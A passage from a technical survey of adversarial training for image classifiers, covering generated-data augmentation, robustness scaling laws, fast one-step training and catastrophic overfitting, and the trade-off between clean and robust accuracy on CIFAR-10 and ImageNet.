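Suitable photographs are not always available, so researchers began generating images instead. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared several kinds of generative model, using a million images from each to train a WideResNet-28-10. All of them helped when mixed with the originals in the best proportion, but only the diffusion model helped much, adding 6.29 points of robust accuracy. Training on the million generated images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 originals alone.

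*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generators trained only on the original training set, slightly above the 65.87% achieved with additional data the year before. Since these generators have no information that the classifier lacks, the benefit probably comes from variety, because millions of different images are much harder to memorise than 50,000. Even unrealistic images made by random Gaussian sampling improved robustness.

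The recipe that later work builds on comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Take a diffusion model called EDM (elucidating diffusion model), trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images and their labels.
2. Request images of each class, using 20 denoising steps. The requested class becomes the label.
3. For a set of one million, generate five million, score them with an ordinary classifier, and keep the top fifth in each class. For larger sets, keep everything.
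4. Fill each minibatch with original and generated images in a fixed ratio. With one million generated images, 30% of the batch are originals. With more, 20% are.
5. Apply the usual crops and flips, attack every image with PGD, and update the weights with TRADES.

An epoch still means 50,000 images, so it takes no longer than before. The largest run used 50 million generated images and lasted 2,000 epochs. It used each original image about 400 times and each generated image less than twice on average. A WideResNet-70-16 trained this way reached 93.25% accuracy on clean images and 70.69% under AutoAttack.

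To see how the number of generated images matters, the same study trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs with different amounts. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears with 500,000 generated images. Increasing the number from one million to 50 million adds only about a percentage point of accuracy at this training length, but a larger set makes longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images and bigger batches, accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the number of epochs from 400 to 800 lowered even the best result.

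The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a fixed network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. Images made in five denoising steps had an FID of 35.54 and gave 57.78% robust accuracy, which was still better than using no generated images. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%. Twenty steps gave an FID of 1.82 and robust accuracy of 63.35%.

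FID only partly explains how useful generated images are for training. When the diffusion model generated images without a requested class and labels were assigned afterwards, 20 steps gave an FID of 1.96 but only 62.45% robust accuracy. The FID was better than that of the ten-step images above, but the robust accuracy was lower, possibly because the labels were less reliable.

### A scaling law for robustness

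Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* how far this approach can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from three generators run at various settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so the results show the value of another new image.

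They then fitted formulas for the test loss, which here is the TRADES loss with β = 5 and so combines clean and robust performance. With the symbols for the exponents changed to avoid confusion with ε and β, their main formula is

L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᵛ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵘ

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data set grows. The third is the loss that would remain even with an infinite network and infinite data. Poor image quality increases the last two terms. According to the fit, the remaining loss is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images.

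Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the main constants from 40 runs with the best generator, and the two quality exponents from runs with three other data sets. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two data sets left out of the fit. It worked poorly for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54 and required a more complicated version of the formula.

The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic additions and multiplications. For good images, the best N grows as the 0.48 power of the budget and the best D as the 0.52 power, so both should grow roughly tenfold when the budget grows a hundredfold. For the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the budget should go to a larger network.

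By this calculation, the record WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%.

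Their largest run trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, counting repeats, with 300 million different generated images and one original for every seven generated ones. It used more than 10²¹ FLOPs and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy, three points above the 2023 record.

The formula predicts slow progress beyond that, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. A small study by the same team found that human accuracy on perturbed images is also about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100- or MI300-class GPUs.

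The estimate of 10³⁰ is very rough because it is about a billion times the computation of the largest run, and small errors in the fitted exponents become enormous over that range. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the three versions of the scaling law already predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for the same image quality. The law also describes only WideResNets trained with one recipe, on one data set and at one ε, so a better architecture or training method could change both the computation needed and the limit. It is safer to conclude that scaling up this recipe brings diminishing returns, since gaining the last three points took several times the computation of the previous record.

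### Using the generator's internal features

A diffusion model can contribute its internal features to training, as well as the images it generates. To remove noise from an image, it has to compute features that describe what the image contains. Huang and colleagues found that these features change less under attack than those of an ordinary classifier, and are more varied than those of an adversarially trained one. The features are not robust enough to use alone, so Huang and colleagues use them to guide training.

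For each training image, they add a small, fixed amount of noise, pass the result through the frozen diffusion model, and record its features from a middle layer. They also pass the PGD-perturbed version of the image through the classifier. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space, and the training loss becomes

L = L_AT − 1.2 × (cosine similarity of the two sets of features)

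L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss. The cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. After training, the diffusion model and the extra network are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

The CIFAR-10 results help separate the effects of data, architecture and alignment. The last two columns give AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

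| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 20 million | Vision transformer | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 70.69% | |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% |

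More data and longer training account for most of the improvement. The effect of architecture is clearest with 50 million images, where the vision transformer scores 0.6 points higher than the WideResNet-70-16 before alignment, though the two also use different optimisers. Alignment adds 2.4 points without generated images and between 0.5 and 1.3 points with them. It also raises clean accuracy, from 84.62% to 89.18% in the first row and from 94.35% to 95.13% in the last.

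The ImageNet experiments separate data and alignment more cleanly, because they test all four combinations on the same networks. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network. Both networks had already learned general visual features before adversarial training, and the generated set had four million images. The figures are AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Training | ConvNeXt-B | Vision transformer |
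|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.40% (71.91%) | 51.62% (73.75%) |
| With alignment | 51.77% (74.53%) | 52.95% (76.23%) |
| With generated images | 54.34% (74.40%) | 54.88% (74.67%) |
| With both | 56.42% (76.30%) | 55.53% (76.86%) |

On both networks, generated images improve robustness more than alignment does, while alignment improves clean accuracy at least as much as generated images do. On ConvNeXt-B, combining the two gives almost the sum of their separate robustness gains, which suggests that the gains come from different sources. The gains overlap more on the vision transformer, where adding alignment to generated images improves robustness by only 0.65 points.

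Huang and colleagues also counted how many feature-space directions each CIFAR-10 network needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The count was 14 with adversarial training alone, 11 with generated images added, and 42 with alignment but no generated images. Generated images therefore seem to concentrate useful information in fewer features, while alignment spreads it over more, so the two probably help in different ways. Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images may help partly because they are easier to classify than real ones, and that image quality may not be the most important factor.

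To test whether any network trained on noisy images would serve as a guide, Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model's encoder as a classifier of noisy images and aligned to its features instead. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any alignment. The diffusion model's features seem to be useful because it learned to generate images, not just to handle noise.

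### The best scores and MeanSparse

This table follows CIFAR-10 accuracy at L∞ 8/255 since 2017. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack, or very close to its result:

| Year | Method | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (ε = 0.031) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Robust self-training | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
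| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 with additional data | Not generated | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Images from an early diffusion model | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Images from EDM | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 sized by scaling law | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 300 million generated | 93.63% | 75.28% |
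| 2026 | Vision transformer with alignment | 50 million generated | 95.13% | 72.03% |

In July 2026, Bunzel listed the MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. The models in that review date from 2024 or earlier.

MeanSparse is the only entry in the table that gets its gain without any training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start with a finished adversarially trained network and leave its weights unchanged. They pass the training set through it once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel just before each activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. They then insert an operation that changes each value a according to this rule:

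- if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, replace a with μ
- otherwise, leave a as it is

With MeanSparse, if a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2, every value between 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and 0.7 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reason that the most common values carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit small changes around them. A suitable α should therefore remove more of the attacker's influence than of the useful signal. On one large CIFAR-10 network, raising α to 0.25 improved accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy from 73.87% to 74.74% and hardly affected clean accuracy. At α = 0.5, both accuracies were lower than without MeanSparse.

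The operation also masks gradients. Its output is flat near the mean, where values are most common, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report two checks on a ResNet-18 with α = 0.2. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. Under a PGD attack they designed to avoid changes the operation would block, accuracy was 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the original network.

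Neither check is conclusive for the record network. Square Attack is much weaker than a good white-box attack, and the adapted PGD attack still computes its gradients through the flat operation. BPDA avoids this problem and lowered the record network's accuracy to 73.10%, which erases the whole gain. The network therefore probably reached 75.28% because it is harder for AutoAttack to attack, not because it is more robust. This leaves 73.71% as the best-supported robust accuracy in the table.

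## The cost in computation and the cheaper variants

Most of the computation in PGD adversarial training goes to the attack. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. One more forward and backward pass then updates the weights. With k steps, each batch takes k + 1 passes in each direction, compared with one in ordinary training. By this count, training should take about 8 times as long with the original seven steps and 11 times as long with ten.

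### Measured times

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured epoch times on CIFAR-10 that were almost exactly proportional to the number of forward and backward passes per batch. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with one pass in each direction, 25.4 seconds with two, and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD, which needs eight.

Other measured slowdowns are well below what counting passes through the network would suggest. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* reports that a WideResNet-28-10 took 2.2 hours to train normally and 14.7 hours with ten-step PGD, a ratio of 6.7. For a ResNet-50, the times were 1.1 and 6.8 hours.

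Two factors probably explain why these ratios are below 11. First, a normal backward pass computes one gradient for each layer's inputs and another for its weights, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. An attack needs only the input gradients, so a program that skips the weight gradients does two units of work per attack step instead of three, counting a forward pass as one unit. Ten such steps and one full update come to 23 units, compared with 3 for ordinary training, a ratio of 7.7. Second, loading the images and updating the weights take the same time in both kinds of training, which lowers the ratio further.

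### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use each backward pass twice. The pass that computes the weight gradient can also return the pixel gradient at almost no extra cost. This gives only one attack step per update, so they train on the same batch m times in a row:

1. Start with the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch, or zero for the first batch.
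2. Compute the loss on x + δ, and get both gradients from one backward pass.
3. Move the weights against the weight gradient.
4. Add ε · sign(∇xL) to δ, and clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat items 2 to 4 until the batch has had m turns, then draw the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. But the network then sees each batch in fewer separate epochs, and clean accuracy falls as m grows.

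On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, free training took 785 minutes and reached 46.33% accuracy under a PGD attack with ten restarts. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.53%.

The method also reduced the hardware needed for adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in about two days on four GPUs, while two earlier projects had used 53 and 128. With m = 4 and ε = 2/255, half the usual ImageNet limit, the model's accuracy was 64.4% on clean images and 43.4% under 100-step PGD. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 31.8%. Two-step PGD training reached 36.3% at the same limit but took 3.5 times as long.

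### Label leaking

FGSM training needs only two passes per batch, but early results were discouraging. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. The network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images with ε = 8/255, which means the attack had made the images easier to classify.

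They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change to the image, and they believe the network learns to recognise the label from that change. The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely and so does not need the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones.

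Hiding the label did not make the network robust. A similar network trained with the least-likely-class attack had only 3.0% accuracy when the same attack took several small steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking in networks whose training attack never used the true label, and finds that a small step in the FGSM direction could lower the loss. Label leaking may therefore be a symptom of a more general problem, in which one-step training teaches a network to make the one-step attack fail.

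### Fast training with a random start

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work by starting from a random point in the epsilon ball. They take one step of size α from there and clip the result back to the ball. They also adopted two techniques from a competition for fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and half-precision arithmetic. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

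| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" describes FGSM training with a random start as being as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy published for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better than the FGSM method.

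The shorter schedule also removed free training's speed advantage over PGD training. Fast training took 6.3 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, free training took 17.4 and PGD training took 17.5. Free training went through the data ten times, with eight updates per batch, and PGD training needed ten epochs that each took about as long as one of those passes. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, fast training matched free training's 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours instead of 52.

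### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the table have 0% robust accuracy, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an example from FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone who tracked only FGSM, the training attack, would have seen an improvement.

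Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network, so a weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse.

Wong and colleagues check for catastrophic overfitting by running five-step PGD on one training batch, and they stop training when accuracy against this attack suddenly drops. Stopping early kept plain FGSM training from collapsing, but its robust accuracy was 38.86%, well below that of FGSM training with a random start.

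### The local-linearity account

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear throughout the epsilon ball, but training can break this assumption. Suppose changing one pixel by t levels raises the loss by 0.1t(8 − t). The slope at t = 0 is 0.8, so FGSM moves the full 8 levels, where the loss is back at its original value. PGD with a step size of 2 stops at t = 4, where the loss is 1.6 higher, an increase that FGSM training would miss.

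Consistent with this example, Wong and colleagues saw that PGD perturbations tended to lie further inside the ball in a collapsed network than in a healthy one, where they were mostly near the ball's edge.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure linearity by gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇xL(θ, x, y), ∇xL(θ, x + η, y))

Here η is random noise from the ball. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and lower for a curved one. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. At the collapse, this gap grew and gradient alignment fell sharply. They found the same failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter alone made the loss strongly nonlinear.

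Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps by giving more varied perturbations, including ones inside the ball. To test it, they trained with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential.

Their explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. With early stopping in both runs, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% with a random start. The random start only postpones the problem, since training with it still collapsed to 0% robust accuracy at ε = 10/255.

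### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy called GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented the collapse in their tests, even at larger ε. But lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which is slow. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 117 for PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 larger images in 200 classes, GradAlign took longer than PGD.

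N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), needs much less computation. It treats the noise as data augmentation instead of as part of the attack. It adds noise to the image, possibly larger than ε, then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image without clipping the result to the ε-ball. In the same benchmark, training took 32 minutes and the model was about as robust as one trained with GradAlign.

N-FGSM also complicates the earlier explanation, because it is more stable than plain FGSM even though its perturbations can be longer. Shorter perturbations therefore cannot be the only way to avoid the collapse.

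### Later explanations

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for early signs of the collapse in individual images. Shortly before it happens, a few one-step perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it. Penalizing these abnormal examples prevented the collapse in its experiments. The penalty did not work reliably in Pan and Yao's runs on Tiny-ImageNet, where the N-FGSM version averaged 8.74% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 11.65 points.

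*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to associate with a particular output. This is close to the original idea of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

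Pan's November 2026 study examines why training does not undo the damage. It compares the current weights with their running average, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy. The loss therefore does little to push the weights back toward the average.

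The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy on 1,000 held-out images under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did when resets were allowed, and only one run needed them.

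The result can depend heavily on when the reset happens. In that run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Resets also fail for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, so they are weak evidence of reliability.

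### Attacking only part of the data

Another way to save time is to keep the multi-step attack but use it only in the later part of training. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* proposes delayed adversarial training, which uses unperturbed images until the training loss levels off and then switches to PGD. This made training up to 2.5 times faster, with similar or better accuracy under PGD. The switch has to come before the learning rate drops, because later switches lowered both clean and robust accuracy. A network fully trained on unperturbed images is therefore a poor starting point.

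Selective adversarial training instead attacks some of the images in every batch. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, choose images whose logits change most under ordinary augmentation. With z(x) for the vector of logits and T(x) for an augmented copy made with IDBH, the score is

s = ‖z(x) − z(T(x))‖₂ / (‖x − T(x)‖₂ + η)

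The small constant η prevents division by zero. The 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores get a PGD perturbation, and the rest stay clean.

Asante and colleagues argue that the loss or the margin at a single point can fail to identify an image near which the model is unstable. They prove that the score never exceeds the steepest change of the logits within a ball that contains both versions of the image. But a flip or a crop usually moves an image far outside the ε = 8/255 ball, so the proof provides little information about stability inside that ball.

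The table compares full PGD training with their method, AGAT, when it attacks 20% of each batch. Robust accuracy is under 50-step PGD:

| Data | Full PGD, robust | AGAT, robust | Full PGD, minutes | AGAT, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 38.49% | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 18.27% | 36.6 | 16.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81% | 12.90% | 230.2 | 114.0 |

On MNIST, AGAT reached 93.52%, compared with 93.86% for full PGD training. The choice of which images to attack mattered, since attacking a random 20% gave only 31.95% on CIFAR-10.

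It is less clear that AGAT beats a well-trained PGD network. The full PGD baseline had 73.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao's PGD network, of similar architecture, reached 85.35% on clean images and 46.31% under 50-step PGD, even without weight averaging. Asante and colleagues also measured robustness only with PGD, not AutoAttack.

The time savings are also uneven, at 14% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. Going by the number of passes, attacking a fifth of the images should reduce the work to well under half. The saving on CIFAR-10 was much smaller than that, possibly because a GPU processes the images in a batch in parallel, so attacking fewer of them takes almost as long. The saving on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because the two baselines probably used different settings. Full PGD training took twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have the same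 number of training images of the same size.

### Robustness lost for each saving

Pan and Yao trained over twenty methods with the same ResNet architectures, 100 epochs, label smoothing and no additional images. Nearly all the methods also used weight averaging, so the fair reference is PGD training with weight averaging. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. The second row comes from Pan's later study, which follows the same protocol:

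| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| One step with logit penalties and resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
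| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |

Plain FGSM keeps some robustness here because Pan and Yao select the best epoch with ten-step PGD, which usually means one before the collapse.

The simplest methods save about 70% of the time, but at this speed they lose between 2.7 points (N-FGSM) and 13.2 points (plain FGSM) on CIFAR-10. Free training loses 6.2 points, much worse than in its original comparison with PGD. FGSM with a random start loses 7.4 points on average, and its results vary widely between runs.

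LIET, a 2025 method that tries to remove label information from training, loses half a point on CIFAR-10 but takes 63% less time. Pan's method matches PGD in about half the time and is slightly ahead on the two harder data sets. However, the PGD baseline lacks the logit penalties, which Pan also tuned separately for each data set, so the comparison doesn't prove that one attack step is as good as several.

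The choice of test can reverse such close comparisons. On CIFAR-10, LIET appears more robust than PGD training under 50-step PGD (55.97% versus 54.17%), but it is slightly less robust under AutoAttack.

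## What the defence costs in ordinary accuracy and what it leaves uncovered

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and papers on new defences rarely report by how much. They compare a defended network with earlier defended networks rather than with an ordinary one. In July 2026, Bunzel published *VanillaBench* to provide the missing comparison for all 186 defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

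### The gap in clean accuracy

The simplest reference is the best accuracy anyone has published on the data set, which is 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. But record holders often have stronger architectures, so part of that gap has nothing to do with the defence. Bunzel therefore also compared each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Where no such figure existed, a related architecture served as a proxy. The table shows by how many percentage points the defended models fall short on average:

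| Setting | Best ordinary model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 of 96 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 of 38 |
| ImageNet, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 30 of 30 |

More than half of the matches, 94 of 184, are proxies, and some are doubtful. The large WideResNet-70-16 is assigned the accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%, which is lower than the 96.0% of the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, so the true gap for the large network is probably wider. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the proxies narrows the gap by 3.5 points but leaves only ten models, which may not be typical. The ImageNet row has no proxies, but its reference networks were trained with an older recipe, which probably makes the gap look smaller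 than it is. The source of the reference matters too, since RobustBench's own ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78%, over a point less than the figure Bunzel used.

On CIFAR-10, a typical defended model is 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than its ordinary counterpart, so it makes about two and a half times as many mistakes.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The defended ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. Better architectures account for some of this. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a range of networks against L∞ perturbations of 4/255. A ResNet-50 reached 65.1% clean and 34.9% AutoAttack accuracy, while Swin-B, a vision transformer, reached 75.05% and 47.42%. The transformer's clean accuracy is close to that of an ordinary ResNet-50, so someone who can run the larger network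 may not notice the loss.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

If adversarial training is data augmentation, it should improve clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with training sets of different sizes. Adversarial training did help when there were few images, mainly on MNIST, but with more images it gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, even when the batches also contained unaltered images.

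To explain the loss, they constructed a data distribution in which the two goals provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

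Combining x₁ with the weak features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. On unaltered data, x₁ contradicts the weak features in about 5% of cases, and the weak features are nearly always right. Since the classifier is wrong on only 1% of examples, it can follow x₁ in at most about a fifth of these conflicts. On attacked examples, the same kind of conflict occurs in 95% of cases, and x₁ is usually right. Following x₁ in a fifth of them gives a robust accuracy of at most 19%. By the same calculation, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%.

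In general, if the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

More training data cannot change this, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. The best possible classifier for unaltered data is not robust.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training on only the pixels that correlate well with the label gave a robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and reduced robustness.

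### Classes that lie far apart

Real image classes may not overlap like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair differs by 0.212, or 54/255, at some pixel value. Balls of radius 8/255 around two images meet only if the images are within 16/255 of each other. MNIST, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet also had separations well above 2ε, after Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

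If the classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. After such a perturbation, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct.

However, building this classifier requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be as far from the training cats as from the training dogs. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that images from different classes could lie closer together in the full distribution than in the samples they measured.

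The two results are compatible because they concern different data. In the distribution Tsipras and colleagues used, the classes overlap, since x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label and normal noise can take any value. When classes are well separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but training may still fail to find it. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed for this by suggesting that ordinary networks may owe some of their accuracy to non-robust features even when a better classifier exists, and that adversarial training stops networks from relying on those features.

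On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from a failure to generalise. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.84% of the unaltered training images but 83.51% of the test images, while an ordinarily trained network had a gap of six points. If robustness and accuracy conflicted on these images, the PGD-trained network could hardly have fit the training set so well while also resisting most attacks on it.

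Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. The improvements were smaller on CIFAR-10, where adding dropout to plain PGD training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, a 2024 paper, likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. The leaderboard results fit this view, since clean and robust accuracy both rose between the 2017 PGD network and the best one from 2024, which trained on 300 million generated images. With a fixed network and data set, there is still a trade-off between the two accuracies, which the weight β adjusts in the TRADES objective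 of Zhang and colleagues. Better data and larger networks can raise both.

### Uneven losses between classes

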